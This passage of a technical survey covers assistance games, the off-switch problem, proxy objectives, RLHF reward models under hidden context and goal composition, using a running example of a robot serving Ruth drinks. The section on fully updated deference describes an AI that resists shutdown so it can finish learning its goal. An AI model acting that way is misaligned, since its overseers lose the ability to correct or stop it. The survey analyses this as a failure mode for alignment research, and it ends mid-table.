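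Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better by sometimes disobeying unless the person is perfectly rational. But a robot whose model lacked some features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but in the long run it still gained as much as possible from its independence. This favours long lists of features, although somebody still has to think of the ones that matter.

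A simple case shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the robot scores small, medium and large coffees as −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features, and can give each feature any weight. Depending on the weights, the best coffee is the large one or the small one, or all three are equally good, but the medium is never the single best choice. If Ruth orders a medium, the robot will conclude that she made a mistake and bring her something else.

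Milli and colleagues use this as a test for missing features. At first, the robot obeys every order. After each one, it checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

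The test can miss a problem Carey describes, in which a robot treats two different actions as one. If its records don't distinguish decaf from ordinary coffee, it will see Ruth order "coffee" every evening and predict her orders perfectly. Once the test period ends, it may serve her ordinary coffee every night.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

A robot that starts with suitable uncertainty about its goal may stop deferring once it has learned enough. This is the problem of fully updated deference, an objection associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that believes one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers approach the off switch, infers that the first is wrong, and now assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the other two.

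Suppose the AI could score 10 on either function if it knew which was correct, but the best compromise between them scores only 4 on each. If it shuts down, people will pursue the correct one and score 6, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI may also be able to avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then maximise that one. This scores 10, so the AI resists shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation of their model, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. They wrote that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

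Making the AI's uncertainty about its goal impossible to resolve doesn't help. According to Arbital, an AI that expects to learn nothing more will average the remaining utility functions and maximise the average, as if it had a single fixed goal. It would also have no reason to defer to people, because deferring makes sense only if their behaviour reveals something about the correct goal.

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the correct function is on the list and the AI interprets the evidence properly, then the 10 it expects is a 10 for people too, so it would be right to resist being switched off. According to Arbital, an AI with such a prior could indeed safely be left to improve itself, but nobody knows how to write one. The dispute is therefore about whether the correct goal is on the list. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines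 an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't quite sure what that colour is. If all its candidate goals involve paperclips, it can learn from people which colour to use, but not that they don't want the paperclips.

Some defenders also think the comparison undervalues shutdown. People who switch off an AI will probably repair it and start it again, so they may do much better than 6. The AI may also take a long time to learn all it can, which would give researchers time to improve its prior. Both replies have some merit, but an AI that is confident in a bad list will assign little value to repairs.

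The objection also depends on θ staying the same. If Ruth keeps forming new wants, a robot whose model allows for this will always have more to learn from her. It may still have an incentive to disable the switch and go on watching her, but consulting her will never become pointless. A robot that assumes her goals are static will grow more confident with every observation and treat her new wants as mistakes.

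### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

A robot may also have one fixed objective that leaves out some of what people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, where more of each is always better for the person but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it to gain slightly more of one in the proxy.

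Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system maximises revenue plus engagement and lowers the other two evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a designer who checked the results early would see only improvement. The total then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero.

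In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which a fixed proxy is certain to push utility below any given level. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either infeasible or low in utility. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns can produce the second condition. If the four attributes traded off one for one without limit, the total would stay at 16 however the system divided them, and the proxy would do no harm.

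They prove that several remedies work, given some smoothness assumptions:

| Remedy | Guarantee | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the omitted attributes fixed | Any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain | The total stays at 16, because revenue and engagement can't both rise |
| Keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the margin | Utility rises for a while, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly | The total rises from 16 |
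| Update the proxy and hold everything outside it fixed | Utility reaches its maximum | Trading diversity for revenue, then well-being for engagement, gives 5 of each and a total of 20 |

The result about omitted attributes falling to their minimum holds up well when goals are messier than those in the model. Its proof depends only on the proxy and the limits on resources, not on the person's own utility function, so it also applies to someone whose priorities depend on context or who has no complete ranking. The remedies are less robust. Updating the proxy requires the person to know at every step which attributes matter most, including those outside the current proxy. Ruth has never considered whether she minds plastic cups, so she can't tell the robot to start counting them. Holding everything unmentioned fixed would protect her, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is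 hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Updating also works only if the robot lets people change its objective, which brings back the off-switch problem.

A proxy can fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose user ultimately wants it to shut down. If the agent mistakenly gets a reward for the steps that lead to shutdown, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

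### When there is no true U

The off-switch calculation assumes that U is a number Ruth knows. She has no ranking of a very good espresso and a very good Darjeeling, so there may be no such number for a choice between them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games in general. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the true utility function the machine is trying to estimate does not exist.

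A robot may mistake a person's lack of a ranking for carelessness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose at random and later reverse the choice, which looks irrational to a robot that assumes a complete ranking. In the coffee example, a robot that treated Ruth's decisions as coin tosses would value deferring at half of 0.6, or 0.3, and would act without her.

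In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the same three researchers propose replacing the single utility function with several. Suppose Ruth values drinks for alertness and for calm, and scores espresso (3, 1), Darjeeling (1, 3), green tea (1.5, 1.5) and water (0, 0). One rule rejects a drink only if another is better on both counts, which eliminates water. A stricter rule keeps only drinks that are best on at least one count, which also eliminates green tea. Both rules keep espresso and Darjeeling, even if the scores of one change slightly. The robot can learn the set of functions from Ruth's choices, provided she can answer "either".

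A set of utility functions describes Ruth better, but the guarantee about deferring then depends on what she does when she can't decide. Suppose she has two utility functions, and a plan is equally likely to be worth (3, −1) or (−1, 3) on them. In either case, she can't say whether the plan is better than nothing. If she plays safe and switches the robot off, deferring is worth 0 on both functions, while acting is worth 1 on average on both, so the robot does better by ignoring her. If she instead stops only plans that are bad on both functions, deferring is never worse than acting on either.

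Another approach, proposed by Benavoli and colleagues, is to rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of success at the task. They show that if the values of the task and of shutdown are independent and simply add up, a robot can't be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. Whether Ruth prefers shutdown has to depend on whether she has asked for it, so a safe design here requires a context-dependent goal. Ranking the order first could protect her even when the robot has the wrong list of tasks. But the researchers say that such a preference is hard to learn from data, and absolute priorities do not support dynamic programming.

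### Preferences that change during the game

Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions but keeps others. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know the prior over the human's objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ from round to round, so Ruth can want coffee in one round and tea in the next. However, θ must always come from the same set Θ, and nature chooses the entire sequence before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what Ruth wants later. The model therefore cannot represent an assistant that serves her green tea every evening until she comes to prefer it.

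## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and rarely use assistance games. In RLHF, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From verdicts to scores

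A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β = 1, so an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

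During training, the penalty for each recorded verdict is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the winning answer. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty.

The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one true score, regardless of who judges it or in what situation. If two annotators disagree, the formula treats their verdicts as noisy measurements of the same score. That score can depend on anything in the prompt. If Ruth types "It's nine in the evening, what should I drink?", a reward model can learn to score tea above coffee. The assumption causes problems when something the prompt doesn't mention affected the verdict.

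### When the hour is missing

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the annotator was applying. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students. The chatbot learns from their feedback to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the few who need the grant.

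Suppose Ruth compares pairs of drinks, making 60% of her comparisons in the morning and 40% in the evening, and nobody records the time. In the morning she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. In the evening she ranks tea above water and puts coffee last because it would keep her awake. The table shows how often each drink wins.

| | Against coffee | Against tea | Against water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
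| Coffee | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Tea | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If the data contain only coffee and tea, coffee wins by 0.6 to 0.4 and gets the higher score. If they also contain water, and Ruth compares every pair equally often, tea gets the higher score by 1.4 to 1.2, even though her opinion of coffee and tea is the same.

The totals in the last column are known in voting theory as Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda counts, given unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any option any score. Training settles when no small change to any score would reduce the penalty, which happens when each drink's predicted wins, added up over all opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising a drink's score always raises its predicted wins, so a drink with more actual wins must end up with a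 higher score.

For Ruth, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for tea, 1.24 for coffee and 0 for water. They predict that tea beats coffee 58% of the time (true figure 40%), that tea beats water 82% of the time (true figure 100%) and that coffee beats water 78% of the time (true figure 60%). Each drink's predicted win rates against the other two still add up to the true total.

A small gap in the scores can have a large effect on the finished chatbot. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With k = 10, a language model that recommended coffee and tea equally often before this training would recommend tea about 21 times as often as coffee afterwards.

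In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. They also note that many developers replace split verdicts with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The fitted ranking then depends on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Coffee wins both its contests, so it would come first.

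### What else is on the list

How often people compare each pair matters too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no scores fit the data exactly, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average, weighting each pair by that frequency. If Ruth compares coffee with tea more than twice as often as she compares either with water, coffee returns to first place.

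The number of near-duplicates can also change the ranking. Suppose the list holds coffee, water and four almost identical cups of tea, and Ruth is indifferent between the teas. Coffee now scores 3.0 and each tea 2.9, so coffee comes first again. This is likely to happen in practice, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If each cup of tea counts as a quarter of a drink, tea comes first, as it did with three drinks. But somebody must decide which answers count as close, which is the problem of individuation again.

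Putting tea first isn't obviously a mistake. If a machine doesn't know the hour and must always serve the same drink, tea is a sensible compromise because it is never Ruth's last choice. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. Whether tea is the best compromise depends on how much Ruth would mind the wrong drink, and her comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for as few as two options and two types of user, unless the data include information about the annotators.

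Bradley–Terry ranks options by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Lapses of attention might fit this condition, but the time of day doesn't, because it affects the utility of coffee much more than that of tea.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the 60% and the 40% are two groups of people. If everyone in the larger group falsely ranks water above tea, tea's total drops to 0.8, water's rises to 1.0, and coffee wins with 1.2.

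### Helpful and harmless in one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a set of comparisons from Anthropic. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which criterion applied. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

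| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on the harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicts a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by a very low score from each distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy. The model gives a probability to each of several possible scores, so an answer that is helpful but harmful can have substantial probability on both high and low scores. Ranking answers by the first percentile of their distributions then penalises the harmful ones. The improvement came from this cautious ranking, since predicting a distribution without it did worse than the ordinary model. In a variant that predicts a mean and a spread, hidden context accounted for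 an estimated 47% of the variation in scores after training on both halves of the data, compared with 11% and 23% for the separate halves. This variant was given no indication that the data mixed two criteria.

This early experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots. It shows that mixing criteria matters, but it doesn't show that the Borda count explains the 25.1%, because most ways of blending the two halves would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. Their simulation is better evidence for the Borda count. Each option in the simulation is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth a, while the others are worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as for an option at 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

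### Supplying the context

The most direct fix is to include what influenced the verdict in the reward model's input. For Ruth, adding the hour to the prompt is enough. But a real user's profile contains many facts, and the model has to identify which ones matter.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users. Each user's profile had about 200 statements of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements about style. The best reward model chose the right answer 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% with a full one. Accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from those statements. Even so, the irrelevant statements clearly reduced accuracy. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred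 style, the models chose style more often, by 33 percentage points. The models were small or are now dated, so current ones may do better.

If nobody has written a profile, developers can put the user's past comparisons in the prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the winners and losers in these comparisons to test whether reward models learn from them. The record then described somebody with the opposite tastes, but 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models were apparently using other clues, such as the topics a user had asked about. The researchers' own method uses each past comparison to change a small set of weights for that user, and swapping the winner and loser reverses the change. With this method, 78% of the correct predictions changed after the swap.

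The table gives their accuracy for a small Qwen model, where guessing would score 50%. In the first two datasets, users care about different qualities in an answer. In the third, each user's preferences come from a different combination of existing reward models.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
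| Personal weights on shared reward functions | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Personal changes to the model's weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Personalisation therefore helps, but the best method still gets more than a third of the verdicts wrong on two of the three datasets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that larger, leading reward models also struggle to choose between answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The simulated users also have stable tastes, so the tests measure how well a method tells people apart, not whether it would notice that Ruth wants different things at different times.

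### Predicting the disagreement

Developers can also keep the context hidden and predict the range of verdicts. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) first examined how people disagree when several of them rate the helpfulness of the same answer from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers. For 24%, the ratings included both low and high scores, which an average describes badly.

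The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. On helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ratings than a single distribution used for every answer. On correctness, they were closer by one measure and slightly further away by two others. The model predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the answers that divided people, but also for 38% of the answers people roughly agreed on.

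The practical gains were modest. The model's average score on standard benchmarks was 66.2, compared with 64.3 for the ordinary reward model whose main network it reuses. Penalising answers with widely spread scores improved choices by less than 0.4 percentage points. Letting the model abstain was more useful. When it skipped the 30% of decisions that were most uncertain, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. A developer could send the skipped cases to a person.

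Comparisons alone don't fully determine these distributions. In a model that predicts a mean and a spread, doubling every mean and spread leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to supply some of the missing information. Even a perfect distribution doesn't show which of coffee's peaks applies at nine in the evening, and sorting Ruth's past choices into groups has the same drawback.

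### Groups and cycles

Another approach is to fit several reward models. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a Bradley–Terry model for each of several hidden groups and lets the weight on each group depend on the prompt. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared reward functions and describes each annotator by a set of weights on them. A handful of comparisons is then enough to estimate a new annotator's weights. The results in the third row of the table above use personal weights of this kind, and they improve on the shared model by one to 20 points.

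To find such groups, developers need to know which verdicts belong together. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of types, under fairly mild conditions. Linking verdicts by person wouldn't help in Ruth's case, because all of them are hers, but linking those she made in the same sitting would reveal the morning and evening patterns, even without a record of the time.

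Groups can also have preferences that no set of scores represents. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues ranks coffee, tea, water; another ranks tea, water, coffee; and a third ranks water, coffee, tea. Two of the three prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to water, and two prefer water to coffee. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people are enough to produce such a cycle, which no reward model can capture. Bradley–Terry gives all three drinks the same score.

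*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which represents each answer by several numbers and compares two answers with a formula whose result changes sign when they swap places. This allows the model to represent cyclic preferences. A developer can then drop scores and look for a policy that does at least as well as any rival in direct comparisons, which is called Nash learning. In the colleagues' case, that policy serves each drink a third of the time.

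In Ruth's case, Nash learning always serves coffee, because coffee beats both tea and water head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over such an option. Adding or removing water no longer changes the result, although near-duplicates still can. Nash learning also has a worst-case guarantee. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the better answer. Halpern and colleagues consider the ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward each method achieves. For large η, this ratio can reach at least about η under the Borda count, but only about η/2 under Nash learning, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per person. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it doesn't prevent Ruth from getting coffee at nine in the evening.

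As of June 2026, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied such methods from voting theory and pluralistic alignment to widely available models.

### Scoring several criteria

When the hidden context is the criterion used to judge a response, developers can ask for a separate score on each criterion. Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would have removed the hidden context in the 2023 experiment. One large training set covers 19 attributes, with each example labelled on only some of them. Other systems have a language model reason through a written rubric before it gives a verdict. *Z-Reward* (2026), which judges generated images, trains a large model to reason about each dimension of a rubric and predict a distribution of scores. It then trains a smaller model to predict that distribution directly.

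*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six kinds of preference and found that they often struggle to capture several at once. Somebody also has to choose the criteria in advance and combine the scores. The right combination depends on the situation, since harmlessness matters more in a question about poisons than in one about drinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an optimiser may push an omitted attribute to its minimum, and this applies to any criterion missing from the rubric.

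Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen even with unlimited data, because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others can outweigh fitting the unanimous one. It could not happen if each answer's score could be set independently.

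### Preferences, reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. For example, Ruth might prefer tea to coffee in the evening because she wants to sleep. If she found out that the coffee was decaf, she might choose it for the same reason. A record of "tea over coffee" leaves that reason out, so a reward model has to extrapolate to decaf without it.

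Another objection is that RLHF mistakes judgements about a particular standard for overall preferences. An annotator who marks a refusal as the more harmless answer may not want the refusal at all. On this view, combining verdicts about helpfulness and harmlessness is a mistake under any voting rule.

They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such a standard might tell it to bring people what they ask for and warn them of consequences they would care about. This works for Ruth at any hour, without a ranking of coffee and tea. But people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. Choosing the principles is a way of aggregating preferences, and somebody still has to decide what to do when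 they conflict.

Defenders of reward models can reply that a score is a training signal, not a theory of value. A teacher can mark essays out of 20 without believing that essays differ in only one respect. A textbook chapter from Manning explains that researchers developed RLHF for tasks where a reward is hard to design by hand. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so a developer who used it to train an assistant to meet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards would still have to score how well each answer met them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Whether a trained system adopts the reward as its own goal is a separate question.

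This reply counters the complaint that one number can't represent a person's values, since one number per answer is enough for Ruth when the prompt includes the hour. But it doesn't justify a signal that changes with the list of alternatives. If the prompt leaves out the hour, adding water to the alternatives can change whether the chatbot learns to recommend coffee or tea.

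## Goals built from smaller goals

Even a few simple conditions can combine into many goals. Suppose Ruth cares about whether a drink is hot, whether it has caffeine and whether it has milk. These three yes-or-no conditions distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of drink. Each goal built from them with "and", "or" and "not" is satisfied by some subset of the 8 kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different goals. A fourth condition raises the number to 65,536, and a fifth to about 4.3 billion. If Ruth can also want a sequence of things, of any length, the number of possible goals is unlimited.

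A theorist could list all 256 goals or describe them with three conditions and a few rules. The second description is much shorter, and it raises the question of what an agent must know to pursue the combinations, which the list obscures.

### What long goals require an agent to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at long composite goals must have learned a world model, which is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent has learned this model in the sense that an observer could work out the estimates from its choices alone.

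The environments have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of goals in the series. "Boil the kettle, then make tea, then wash the cup" has depth three. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

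The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving each composite goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so with δ = 0.2 it succeeds at least 80% as often as a perfect agent. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate. Then, for n greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

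If P is one half, the error is at most 0.16 for a perfect agent at depth 21 and at most 0.05 for a perfect agent at depth 201. The 0.16 bound also holds for an agent at depth 201 that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, so long goals can make up for poor performance. For long goals and nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

To recover a probability, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose Ruth's coffee machine jams half the time, and a robot has this goal: either raise your left arm and then get coffee on at most k of ten attempts, or raise your right arm and then get coffee on more than k. The robot can't influence the machine, so the best it can do is pick the more likely bet, and the arm it raises shows which one it picked. With k = 4, the chance of at most four coffees is 38%, so a perfect robot raises its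 right arm. With k = 5, the chance of at most five is 62%, so it raises its left. The observer estimates the chance of getting coffee by subtracting a half from the k at which the robot switched and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 0.45. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 50 and the estimate is 0.495.

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the robot first raises an arm and then, for each attempt, has to return to the machine and get a particular result. Depth matters because with a single attempt, the robot's choice would show only whether coffee is more likely than a jam.

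Richens and colleagues also consider agents with depth-one goals, which the next state must satisfy. They prove that even a perfect agent's choices then reveal nothing about the size of any particular probability. Suppose every button in Ruth's kitchen had the same chance of producing coffee. Any choice of button would be optimal, so the agent's choices couldn't show whether that chance was 1% or 99%. Goals of eventually reaching one state are hardly more informative. In these environments, a perfect agent always reaches that state, and its route shows which steps are possible but not how likely they are.

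A theorist whose goal list contains only states to reach therefore can't use the theorem. A finite list is still enough, since the proof uses only about n composite goals, all built from a fixed, finite set of states. But these goals must have internal structure, so that an observer can change k by one and leave everything else the same.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With test goals of length 100, the average error was about 0.16 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and about 0.03 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers built these agents around an explicit world model, so the experiment tests the extraction method and not whether other kinds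 of agent learn such a model.

The observer here knows the agent's goals and infers the environment, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could use an extracted model to check an AI's plans, and the guarantee on the model's accuracy improves as the AI gets better at long tasks. But the theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also establishes only that an agent's choices contain information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

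### Combining tasks with logic

Training an agent separately on each of Ruth's 256 goals would be wasteful. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can learn a few tasks and then perform any logical combination of them without more training.

Suppose a robot fetches Ruth a drink from a food hall, and its trip ends when it picks one up. Each task gives a reward of 2 for an acceptable drink and 0 for any other. "And" takes the smaller of two rewards and "or" takes the larger. "Not" subtracts the actual reward from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards.

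| Task | Coffee | Peppermint tea | Water | Cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Caffeine-free | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hot and caffeine-free | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot or caffeine-free | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not hot | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Combining the rewards is easy, but the robot also has to know how to reach the right drink. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns the value of each action for reaching the nearest acceptable drink. If coffee is the nearest hot drink and water the nearest caffeine-free one, the robot has learned nothing from either task about how to reach the peppermint tea. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the robot learn a separate value for each action and each drink, with a large penalty for ending up with a different drink. They prove that applying the same three rules to these values gives the exact values for the combined task.

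In a grid of four rooms, an agent learned two tasks, reaching the top two rooms and reaching the left two rooms. It could then perform all 16 tasks that can be built from those two with logical operations. In a video game with six kinds of object, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

The proof assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions, that actions have deterministic results, and that tasks differ only in their final rewards. The full algebra also requires those rewards to take only two values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking several of these assumptions made little difference in further experiments.

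These assumptions keep the goal list. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that the tasks in the algebra correspond exactly to the subsets of a list of end states. "Hot and caffeine-free" is another name for the set containing peppermint tea. The robot needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every drink is acceptable and one in which none is. For any other task, it takes the values for the wanted drinks from the first and the values for the unwanted drinks from the second.

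This shortcut can fail when actions have random results. Suppose Ruth's robot can press one of three buttons, once. Button A makes coffee 60% of the time and otherwise jams, button B does the same with tea, and button C always makes a drink, with a 50% chance of coffee and a 50% chance of tea. A is best if Ruth accepts only coffee, B if she accepts only tea, and C if she accepts either. But a robot that uses the larger of the two separate values will never press C, because it rates C at 50% and the other buttons at 60%. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n end states, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of acceptable results can have a different best action. For the eight kinds of drink, that could mean 255 different best actions. In their tests on a 16-room grid, the shortcut stayed close to the best possible performance when moves rarely went astray and fell further behind as moves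 went astray more often.

### Goals combine, but the best behaviours do not

Abel and Ho use a rat to show that averaging the best behaviour for each goal may not produce the best behaviour for the goals combined. In one situation, the rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, so its best path bends towards the blue cheese. In another, it wants the large cheese and a small pink one, so its best path bends the other way. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight to the large cheese, and it misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three should collect both small cheeses on its way to the large one, and to find that path it has to combine the goals before working out what to do.

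Nangue Tasse and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they combine values for every end state, which contain much more information than the best behaviour does. But their "and" requires a single end state that satisfies both conditions, so it can't express the rat's goal of collecting several things on one trip. Skill Machines, later work by some of the same researchers, uses temporal logic to chain logical tasks in order.

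Choosing a goal language therefore involves a trade-off between what it can express and how easily an agent can plan with it. The standard language is Markov reward, in which the reward depends only on the most recent step. Abel and Ho compare it with other languages, and the table adds examples for Ruth.

| Goal language | Example | Expressive power compared with Markov reward | Supports dynamic programming |
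|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Tracks the whole range of possible totals, not just the average | Same | Yes |
| Constrained | The best coffee within an average daily budget | Greater | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive | Good coffee, with a penalty for unpredictable quality | Greater | Yes |
| Satisficing | Any drink that is good enough | Greater | Unknown |
| Temporal logic | Something hot, then water | Greater, including the order of events | Yes |
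| Reward programs | A point for each different drink this week | Greater, including time and composition | Varies |

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A small example shows what Markov reward leaves out. Ruth suspects that either coffee or tea is giving her headaches. To find out, she wants her robot to serve the same drink every morning and evening for a while, and she doesn't mind which. The model has two states, morning and evening, which alternate whatever she drinks. Let M be the total discounted reward from the mornings and E the total from the evenings, with a subscript for the drink.

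| Morning and evening drinks | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
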